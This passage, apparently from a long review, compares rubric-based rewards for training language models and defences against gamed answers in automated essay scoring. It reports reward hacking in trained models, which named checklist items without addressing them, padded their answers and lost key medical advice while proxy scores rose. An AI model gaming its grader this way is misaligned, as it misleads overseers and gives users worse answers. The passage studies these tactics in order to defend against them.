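Neither strictness nor the failure clauses made much difference. Giving each group partial credit on a four-level scale lowered the result from 36.8 to 36.3, and removing most of the failure clauses lowered it to 34.5, a drop about as large as the variation between runs. Merging everything into one all-or-nothing verdict gave 36.9 but lowered coverage to 33.5. In that version, all eight answers to a question received the same reward about two thirds of the time, and those cases provided no training signal. The only thing the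 better rewards have in common is that the judge's verdict on a single item never earns points by itself.

### Other explanations for the fall

Excess length alone doesn't explain the difference between rewards, because halving the length limit made the answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness by only about a point. However, the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, and the experiment doesn't show what would have happened at 3,000 characters.

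The study also tested a penalty for drifting from the untrained model's behaviour. A strong penalty brought appropriateness under the weighted sum back to 49.3, mostly by preventing the model from learning, since coverage rose by less than two points. A moderate penalty showed a clearer difference between the rewards. The weighted sum produced 27.9 for appropriateness and 27.7 for coverage, while ProRubric produced 48.0 and 30.5. Combining ProRubric with a moderate penalty therefore kept most of the untrained model's appropriateness and still gained some coverage.

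Missing criteria also mattered. When the researchers added one item asking the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking, appropriateness under the weighted sum rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping achieved. With the overall mark, the same item raised appropriateness from 36.7 to 44.1. This supports Mahmoud and colleagues' view that checklists leave out important faults. The item closely resembles one that Viswanathan's team had added to guard against overviews.

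The improvement may overstate the extra item's benefit, however, because the item measures nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria. The judge also applied the item crudely, failing 54% of the untrained model's answers, 82% after the researchers added checklist terms, and only 57% after they deleted the most important sentence. The item seems to have discouraged padding but done little to preserve the key advice.

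### How much depends on the judge

Every score in this comparison comes from a language model. On the appropriateness criteria, the main judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement). It agreed with physicians less on complex responses.

Two other judges confirmed that the weighted sum did worse than grouping or the overall mark, but they differed on how much worse. Doubao-lite is from the same family as the training judge, and by its scores the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 8 points instead of 28. It also gave the model trained on overall marks 77.8, almost the same as the untrained model's 78.0. The study argues that a judge so similar to the training judge will miss the faults that training exploited. This is plausible, since Doubao-lite often passed long answers on physicians'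 criteria where the main judge failed them. GPT-5.6-luna, from a third family, gave every model lower scores and put grouping slightly ahead of the overall mark.

Blind comparisons without a checklist suggest a similar conclusion in medicine. DeepSeek preferred the untrained model to the one trained on the weighted sum in 66% of the pairs it could decide, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%. DeepSeek preferred the untrained model to the ProRubric model in only 33% of pairs, but GPT-5.6-luna did so in 80%. No clinicians judged the answers, so these experiments don't show which model a doctor would choose.

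### Reading the incentives before training

Before any training, the researchers also ran a scripted test on the rewards. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how much each edit changed the reward, in points out of 100.

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Items in groups | Overall mark | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
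| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Rephrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Only the weighted sum rose much when the answer simply mentioned a name. The overall mark also fell when the answer recommended an unnecessary test, even though the checklist had no item against it. Here, a judge that reads the whole answer does seem to detect something that separate verdicts on each item miss.

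All four rewards only weakly penalized deleting the key advice. The deletion lowered scores by at most 2.2 points, not much more than the effect of a harmless rephrasing. Grouping should make the penalty large, but a group that has already failed for another reason has no credit left to lose, and the untrained model probably failed many of its groups. Trained models get the same weak penalty until they can complete most of a group.

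### Science and creative writing

The weighted sum did the most harm in medicine. The study compared medicine with other fields by grading 200 answers from each on four general criteria, including whether the answer deals with the main request first and avoids unnecessary material. These scores are not comparable with the appropriateness scores above.

| Field | Change after training on the weighted sum | Change after training on ProRubric |
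|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| General dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Changing the aggregation while keeping the items recovered much of the loss in dialogue and medicine, but not in science. There, neither the overall mark nor the grouped original items recovered more than 3.2 points, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5. Changing the aggregation probably helped less in science because the items require real work, such as deriving the minimum energy for a reaction. Inserting a name left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 tests, so there was little of the easy gaming that grouping blocks in medicine. The science reward did rise for correct material that nobody had requested, and the answers came to include a lot of it.

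Whether that makes them worse depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. DeepSeek preferred the trained model's science answers in 262 of 300 blind comparisons, even though it had marked the same model down for redundancy. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 151 comparisons and the trained one in 15, with the rest undecided. A student who wants every relevant point and a colleague who wants a quick answer would disagree in the same way. On ResearchQA, a benchmark that rewards broad coverage of the scientific literature, the weighted sum beat ProRubric by 62.9 to 61.1.

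Writing is the clearest exception. Every reward tested improved it, and in blind comparisons both judges almost always preferred the model trained on the weighted sum to the untrained one. Training on the overall mark still gave a better result than training on the sum, 66.0 to 58.4, in the one run that compared them. The study doesn't establish why writing improved. The writing reward also gave credit for extra material, which encouraged padding, but the model may have worked the material into the text instead of adding it at the end. The science checklists were also much shorter than the others, averaging 7.5 items per question instead of about 30. Because the four fields differ in both their tasks and their checklists, the results can't show which difference matters.

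### Why aggregation matters less on finished answers

Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *From Structure to Validity*. They had two judge models decide each checklist item, combined the same verdicts in four ways, and measured how often each total favoured the better of two existing answers. The four totals did so 72.2% to 73.2% of the time for one judge and 71.3% to 73.3% for the other. They concluded that sophisticated ways of combining verdicts add little once the items and verdicts are fixed.

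No model in that test was trained to raise its score, which could explain the difference. But the test also compared a narrower range of methods. All four were weighted sums that differed only in how they set the weights, and none required groups of criteria to be met together or used a holistic score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also found that changing the weights made almost no difference, even under training (25.3 against 26.0), so the two studies agree where they overlap.

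There is good evidence that training pressure also matters. Training can quickly break the usual link between meeting the easy items and meeting the important one, and the choice of scoring rule then matters much more. In a repeat of the medical experiment, appropriateness under the weighted sum fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps, while under ProRubric it was still 50.3.

Checklist scores did no such harm when the researchers used them to select training examples. They trained the model to imitate a published set of answers, each of which had the highest checklist score of six candidates. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, well above the untrained model's score. Part of that gain may come from imitating a better writer, but the checklist still seems to have been a useful guide. Choosing the best of six finished answers optimizes for the score much less strongly than hundreds of rounds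 of reward do.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by applying the weighted sum, the groups and the overall mark to pairs of answers written before training and to pairs written after it. If the three rules pick the better answer equally often before training but not after, pressure is the cause. The scripted edits suggest that it is, since they imitate what trained models do and the rules disagreed about them. Qian and colleagues also ran a training experiment, but it compared sources of checklists, not aggregation rules. It reported only HealthBench scores, which rose by less than a point and would not have revealed a fall in appropriateness.

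When a judge gives graded scores instead of yes or no, the way item scores are combined can affect how finished answers rank. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* points out that items with equal weights then have unequal influence. If meeting one item typically raises the judge's score by 30 and meeting another raises it by 10, the first counts three times as much. In one test, the average score ranked the answer that met more items first in 99% of pairs when this imbalance favoured that answer, but in only 86% when it favoured the other. Limiting how far any one item can move the total improved the rankings. However, the study defines the better answer as the one that meets more items, so an answer padded with easy items would still count as better.

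## Countermeasures that have been tested

Grouping a checklist's items recovers part of the quality that models lose when trained to maximize a weighted sum of item scores. Other defences keep the weighted sum. Exam boards and AI developers have searched for gamed answers, retrained the scorer, changed the checklist or chosen weights that take manipulation into account.

### Matching answers against known templates

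Pearson's detector for its English test compares each answer with a list of known templates. Samant and colleagues cut the templates into short pieces, because candidates often mix text from several. The program searches the answer for passages that closely match a piece of a template or the question. It then counts the words that match neither, which are presumably the candidate's own, and a random forest uses these counts to classify the answer. The team avoided training a classifier on the raw text because it would have learned the templates in its training data and missed others. Staff can add a new template to the list without retraining the model.

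Experts labelled 319 answers as containing little or no template text, some, or a lot, and only the last group counted as gamed. The detector was trained on 213 of these answers. On the other 106, it caught 32 of the 55 gamed answers and flagged none of the 51 others. It flags an answer only if its confidence is at least 0.8. A lower threshold would catch more templates but also flag more honest candidates.

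The labels are uncertain too. In the separate set of 4,000 answers on which two raters agreed 77% of the time, each rater called about 71% of the answers templated. Two people handing out labels at random in those proportions would agree on 59%. A statistic called kappa measures how far the raters got from chance towards perfect agreement:

kappa = (0.7725 − 0.5897) / (1 − 0.5897) ≈ 0.446

Raters often gave a candidate the benefit of the doubt the first time they saw a template, and recognised it only after seeing nearly the same wording several times. Both the raters and the program may therefore miss the first candidates to use a new template.

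The detection rate fell steadily after the detector's first release. Influencers told their followers that the "algorithm had changed", and the team found new templates in recent answers and on social media. Each new version raised the rate, which then fell again. Pearson has redacted the rates and dates, so outsiders can't tell how quickly candidates adapt.

Online videos for candidates also increasingly warn that a template alone won't earn a high score. They tell candidates to address the question, fill the template's gaps with more than single words and avoid mistakes. If candidates follow this advice, the detector has led some of them to practise the skills the test is meant to measure.

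### How many flags are wrong

A detector's false alarms depend heavily on how many essays are honest. Suppose 500 of 100,000 essays are gamed, and a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed essays | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Honest essays | 995 | 98,505 | 99,500 |

About 69% of the flagged essays are honest, even though the detector wrongly flags only 1% of honest essays. If 20,000 essays were gamed instead, the same detector would flag 18,000 gamed essays and 800 honest ones, so only about 4% of its flags would be wrong.

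Reducing false alarms usually means missing more gaming. If a stricter threshold caught only 58% of the 500 gamed essays but wrongly flagged 0.1% of the honest ones, it would flag 290 gamed essays and about 100 honest ones. An exam board that takes marks off automatically should probably prefer the stricter threshold.

Pearson's test included too few honest answers to show how often its detector flags honest candidates. A detector that wrongly flags nearly 6% of honest answers would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of 51. At that rate, it would wrongly flag almost 6,000 of the 99,500 honest essays. The evidence is much stronger for Cahill and colleagues' detector for BABEL essays, which flagged only 90 of 434,656 real essays.

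Before using a new version, Pearson staff therefore also run it on a large set of recent answers at several thresholds and check a sample of the flagged ones by hand. This is a better test of false alarms than the 106 answers, although Pearson hasn't published the results.

### Letting the machine call for another reader

A wrong flag does less harm if it only sends the essay to a human reader. In the example, this would take 1,445 extra readings, and the 995 honest writers who were flagged would lose marks only if the reader also misjudged them.

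Under the GRE's check-score model, e-rater's score never counts towards any essay's result and can only bring in a second human reader. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014) report in *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine* that if the two readers' marks differ by more than a point, the exam board obtains a third mark.

An extra reading protects honest candidates whose essays e-rater misscores because of their style. For example, many of the essays from mainland China that e-rater scored too high probably just got another reading.

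Under this model, a person still reads every essay at least once. If a fifth of 100,000 essays need a second reader, the exam board pays for 120,000 readings, plus a few third readings, instead of the 200,000 needed for two people to read every essay. This is still far more expensive than the Texas arrangement, in which people read about a quarter of the answers.

The check also fails when an essay fools both the reader and the machine. A long essay with an impressive memorised opening may get a generous mark from both, and because the marks agree, the check misses the error. The 2014 chapter describes the procedure for ordinary scoring and doesn't report a trial with essays written to exploit it.

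### Training a scorer on known tricks

Another defence, adversarial training, adds gamed answers marked as wrong to the scorer's training data. Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues tried it on ACTA, a scorer for medical exams, in *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (2025). ACTA finds the human-marked answer closest in meaning to a new answer and, if the two are similar enough, copies its mark. The researchers had 36,735 real answers to 71 questions, most of which asked for something short, such as a diagnosis.

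The researchers generated three kinds of gamed answer. The first copied words from the description of the patient, the second used ChatGPT's summary of that description, and the third listed a correct answer together with plausible wrong ones. The exam's rules count such a list as wrong. In one experiment, the scorer was trained on examples of all three kinds. In another, it was trained on two and tested on the third. The table gives the share of gamed answers that the scorer accepted.

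| Trick | No adversarial training | Trained on all three tricks | Trained on the other two | Trained on the other two, several models combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words copied from the question | 6.1% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 4.0% |
| Summary of the question | 18.9% | 3.6% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Correct answer listed with wrong ones | 43.5% | 4.1% | 6.7% | 6.8% |

Training worked well on the tricks it included and carried over to two of the three unseen ones, but a scorer used alone became no better at rejecting copied words. Combining ACTA's verdict with those of other medical language models reduced the rate at which copied words were accepted to 4.0%. The improvement on summaries is less surprising because summaries share many words with copied passages, which the scorer had already trained on. A trick that didn't resemble the training examples would be a harder test.

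The scorer remained accurate on real answers, with an F1 score of about 0.98 out of 1 before and after training. F1 combines wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers in one number, so a small rise in unfair rejections could go unnoticed. The researchers warn that such training could penalise legitimate ways of answering, especially those used by people writing in a second language. They also simulated all the gamed answers, and real candidates may cheat differently.

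GPT-4 was also tested as a scorer, without special training, on 100 answers of each kind. It accepted 1% of the lists and 3% of the summaries, but 11% of the answers made of copied words. In some of these cases, GPT-4 worked out the disease from the question and gave the candidate credit for its own diagnosis. It also sometimes rejected correct answers with small spelling mistakes. Replacing the scorer with GPT-4 would therefore reduce the risk of accepting lists and summaries, but increase the risk of rejecting correct answers from honest candidates.

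### Leaving out checklist items at random

AI developers can also vary what the score rewards during training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random share of each checklist's items at every training step and used the weighted sum of the remaining items as the reward. All 16 answers to a question were scored on the same items, so their rewards were comparable. Evaluation always used the full checklist. The change takes one line of code and needs no extra calls to the judge.

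The researchers trained models with up to eight billion parameters on medical and science questions. GPT-4o-mini provided the proxy score, which training optimized. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per token, graded answers to a separate set of questions. Claude's grade was the reference score, which the paper calls the gold score. A strict reference judge would produce a large gap between the two scores even without gaming, so the gap's growth during training is more informative than its size. With the full medical checklist, the gap widened from 29 to as much as 44 percentage points. The reference score peaked around step 240 and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

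The table gives results for the largest model. "Late" means the average from step 400 to step 600.

| Items dropped | Medicine: best reference score | Medicine: late reference score | Medicine: late gap | Science: best reference score | Science: late reference score | Science: late gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.3 | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.2 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.7 | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.9 |
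| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 38.4 | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In science, the late score with half the items dropped was still 12 points below that run's best. A developer who can run the reference judge every 20 steps could train on the full checklist and keep the best version, which scored 67.5, compared with dropout's late score of 57.4. Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who can't check often enough to know when to stop.

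The gains in medicine may also be partly due to chance. The researchers repeated only one setting, the four-billion-parameter medical model with about half the items dropped. It scored 26.2 in the first run and 23.1 in the second, compared with 23.2 in the single run without dropout. The science results are more convincing because all six dropout runs, at three model sizes, had higher late scores than the corresponding runs without dropout.

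It isn't obvious why dropout should help. Dropping items at random shrinks every answer's average lead over the others by the same factor, which the training method cancels out, so only the added noise remains. Let dₖ be the difference between one answer's verdict on item k and the average verdict for the group of 16. The answer's lead over the group is the sum of wₖdₖ. If each item is dropped independently with probability f, then

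variance of the lead = f × (1 − f) × (w₁²d₁² + w₂²d₂² + … + wₘ²dₘ²)

With f = 0.5, a 6-point lead has a variance of 9 if it comes from a single item and 1.5 if it comes from six one-point items. The researchers suggest that the higher variance slows down tricks that depend on one item, but they present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

The same reasoning suggests a possible drawback. The signal is also noisy when one heavily weighted item decides which answer is better, and steadier when an answer leads by collecting many easy points. In the chest-pain example, half of the training steps would ignore whether the model told the person to call an ambulance. The researchers mention exempting items that should never be dropped, but they haven't tested this.

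Near-duplicate items weaken dropout. If three items reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Block dropout removes similar items as a unit, which raises that chance to 50%. Block dropout had higher reference scores than ordinary dropout in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. However, the largest gain came from the medical setting that the researchers ran twice, and the first run of ordinary dropout in that setting beat both runs of block dropout.

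### Repairing a checklist before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for weaknesses in scoring checklists before training starts. Their system, RubricArmor, has one language model write an answer that satisfies every item on a checklist but fails the task. For a question about the capital of France, the answer could name Paris correctly but place it in Asia. The scoring judge confirms that the answer gets full marks, and a separate quality judge, which doesn't see the checklist, confirms that the fault is real and serious. Another model then revises the checklist. The system accepts the revision if the bad answer now fails at least one item and a reviewer finds that the other valid items are intact. This repeats for up to seven rounds.

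The researchers tested the checklists on pairs of answers where the better one was already known. Checklists written in one attempt favoured the better answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the strongest competing method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. Accuracy was lower when the attacking model only described possible faults instead of writing out bad answers (71.7%), and when it wrote answers without deliberate faults (72.8%). The average checklist grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 items on one of the benchmarks, so the improvement came mostly from better items.

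The test for accepting a repair is weak, however, because a bad answer only has to fail one item. An answer that fails one of five equally weighted items still scores 80%. The attacker, quality judge and repairer also used the same underlying model, so a fault that this model doesn't detect could survive every round.

Training three small models with RubricArmor's checklists also gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons. The researchers describe their evidence that RubricArmor reduces reward hacking as indirect, because they didn't track a proxy and a reference score during training.

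A designer can also measure a checklist's weaknesses directly. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, calculate how much of the score an answer keeps if it fails one core item and meets everything else. They use the core item with the smallest weight, which gives the worst case. When all weights are positive,

score kept = 1 − (weight of the lightest core item / total weight)

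The ambulance item is the only core item in the chest-pain checklist, so the result is 1 − 3/12 = 0.75. The average was 0.95 across 60 checklists that human experts wrote for two benchmarks of AI agents. It was that high partly because each item on a list of 20 equally weighted items is worth only 5%. To get a much lower figure, a designer has to shorten the list, give the core items more weight or stop adding up the items.

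The researchers also compared the weights with judgements of how essential each item was. In 10 of the 48 checklists where this comparison was possible, less essential items tended to carry more weight. The "expert panel" that made these judgements consisted of five personas simulated by GPT-5.5, so human specialists might disagree.

Measures of checklist quality can also be gamed. Merging several items into one made a checklist worse but raised its average relevance, since a merged item touches on more of the task. A system that writes checklists to maximise this measure would learn to merge items. Aich and colleagues recommend reporting the number of items alongside relevance. They haven't yet tested whether models trained on checklists that score better on these measures give better answers.

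### Correcting for length

Because so many scorers reward length, an obvious defence is to charge for it. A simple penalty subtracts a fixed amount for every character beyond a limit:

final score = checklist score − p × (characters beyond the limit / 1,000)

Choosing p is difficult. Suppose an answer to the chest-pain question has reached the limit, and the writer can add a 100-character reminder to rest, worth 1/12 of the score. Adding the reminder lowers the net score only if p is above about 0.83. But then adding a 300-character explanation of why the person needs an ambulance, worth 3/12, lowers it too. The penalty is the same for useful and useless text of equal length, and it may even encourage a model to name checklist items without discussing them, since that takes few characters.

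Evaluators can instead correct for length when they compare finished models. AlpacaEval 2.0 estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its rival's, much as Arena adjusts for style. In the RubricArmor experiments, the seven-billion-parameter model won 27.7% of comparisons before training, or 28.9% after the correction. Training with ChasingTail, a rival method of writing checklists, raised the uncorrected figure to 40.0% but the corrected one only to 31.9%, so correcting for length removed about three quarters of the gain. Training with RubricArmor raised the two figures to 39.6% and 33.6%.

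This correction is applied only after training, so it reveals padding but doesn't remove the incentive to pad. Like Arena's correction, it can also penalise answers that are longer for good reason. Limiting length during training isn't sufficient either. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, halving the limit recovered very little quality.

### Rules that expect manipulation

Each of these defences responds to a trick that somebody has already used or imagined. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023), in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, instead chose each input's weight after measuring how easily people could change it. Their experiment in Kenya imitated digital lending, where companies use records of phone behaviour to decide whom to lend to. Borrowers learn which behaviour raises their credit limit, and several lenders have restricted lending after such manipulation.

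The participants were adults with smartphones who could travel to a research centre in Nairobi, where they installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. According to the experiment's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, the app then offered each person a new challenge every week. Some challenges paid people directly for one kind of behaviour, such as making more calls. The researchers assigned these payments at random, which let them estimate how much people changed each behaviour for money. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones, and texts were easier to change than calls. A simple average, such as the average length of a call, was easier to change than the variation in call lengths. People who described themselves as good with technology found manipulation easier.

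The researchers use these estimates to choose the weights. Suppose a behaviour has weight β in the score, and changing it by an amount s takes effort ½cs², where c measures how hard it is to change. The person gains βs, so their best choice is s = β/c. With a weight of 2, a behaviour with c = 1 moves by 2 units, while one with c = 10 moves by 0.2. The researchers' method chooses weights that fit the behaviour they expect once people respond to the rule, whereas an ordinary regression fits people's behaviour before the rule exists.

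In the final stage of the experiment, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as having a certain characteristic, such as a high income. Sending more texts doesn't make anyone richer, so any change in behaviour was gaming. Rules that took manipulation into account classified people more accurately than ordinary ones.

The experiment also varied how much people knew about the rule. Disclosing it reduced the performance of ordinary rules by 17% on average, but that of the manipulation-aware rules by only 6%. The researchers also estimated the total loss in performance from making rules public at less than 8%, by comparing the best rule when everyone knows the rules with the best rule when they stay secret. The researchers have since revised the study as *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), so the final figures may differ.

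Applying this method to essays would be harder. An exam board would have to pay students to lengthen their essays or use rarer words, then measure how much the essays changed. It would also have to separate gaming from real improvement. The estimates would go out of date whenever a coaching school found an easier way to raise a feature's value.

### Who bears the cost

| Defence | Honest people or answers at risk | Can the method be public? | Main expense |
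|---|---|---|---|
| Template detector | Candidates who rely on stock phrases | In outline, but the list of templates is safer secret | Constant updates and checks by hand |
| Check-score model | Few, since people decide the mark | Yes | At least one human reading per essay |
| Adversarial training | Unknown; unusual correct answers are the likeliest | Mostly, though untested tricks remain a risk | Generating gamed answers and retraining |
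| Rubric Dropout | Answers whose main merit is one decisive item | Yes | Almost none |
| Checklist repair | Correct answers that a badly revised item excludes | Yes | Several rounds of model calls per checklist |
| Length penalty | Thorough writers | Yes | Almost none |
| Manipulation-aware weights | People who do well on an input that now counts for less | Yes | Experiments to measure how people respond |

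The defences that are easiest to apply tend not to distinguish honest people from gamers. A length penalty lowers the score of every long answer, whether or not it is padded. Manipulation-aware weights have a milder form of the same problem, since someone who naturally sends many texts gets less credit because others could copy that behaviour. A detector can assess people individually, but a person needs to review its flags to keep mistakes rare.

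Secrecy matters most for the template detector, because a candidate who knows its list of templates can avoid them. Even without seeing the list, candidates learned enough from their results to change templates. Björkegren and colleagues criticise the usual combination of secrecy and retraining because the operator learns about a trick only after making wrong decisions. Pearson's updates work this way, so candidates who use a new template before the next update may keep marks they didn't earn, while those who use it afterwards lose them.
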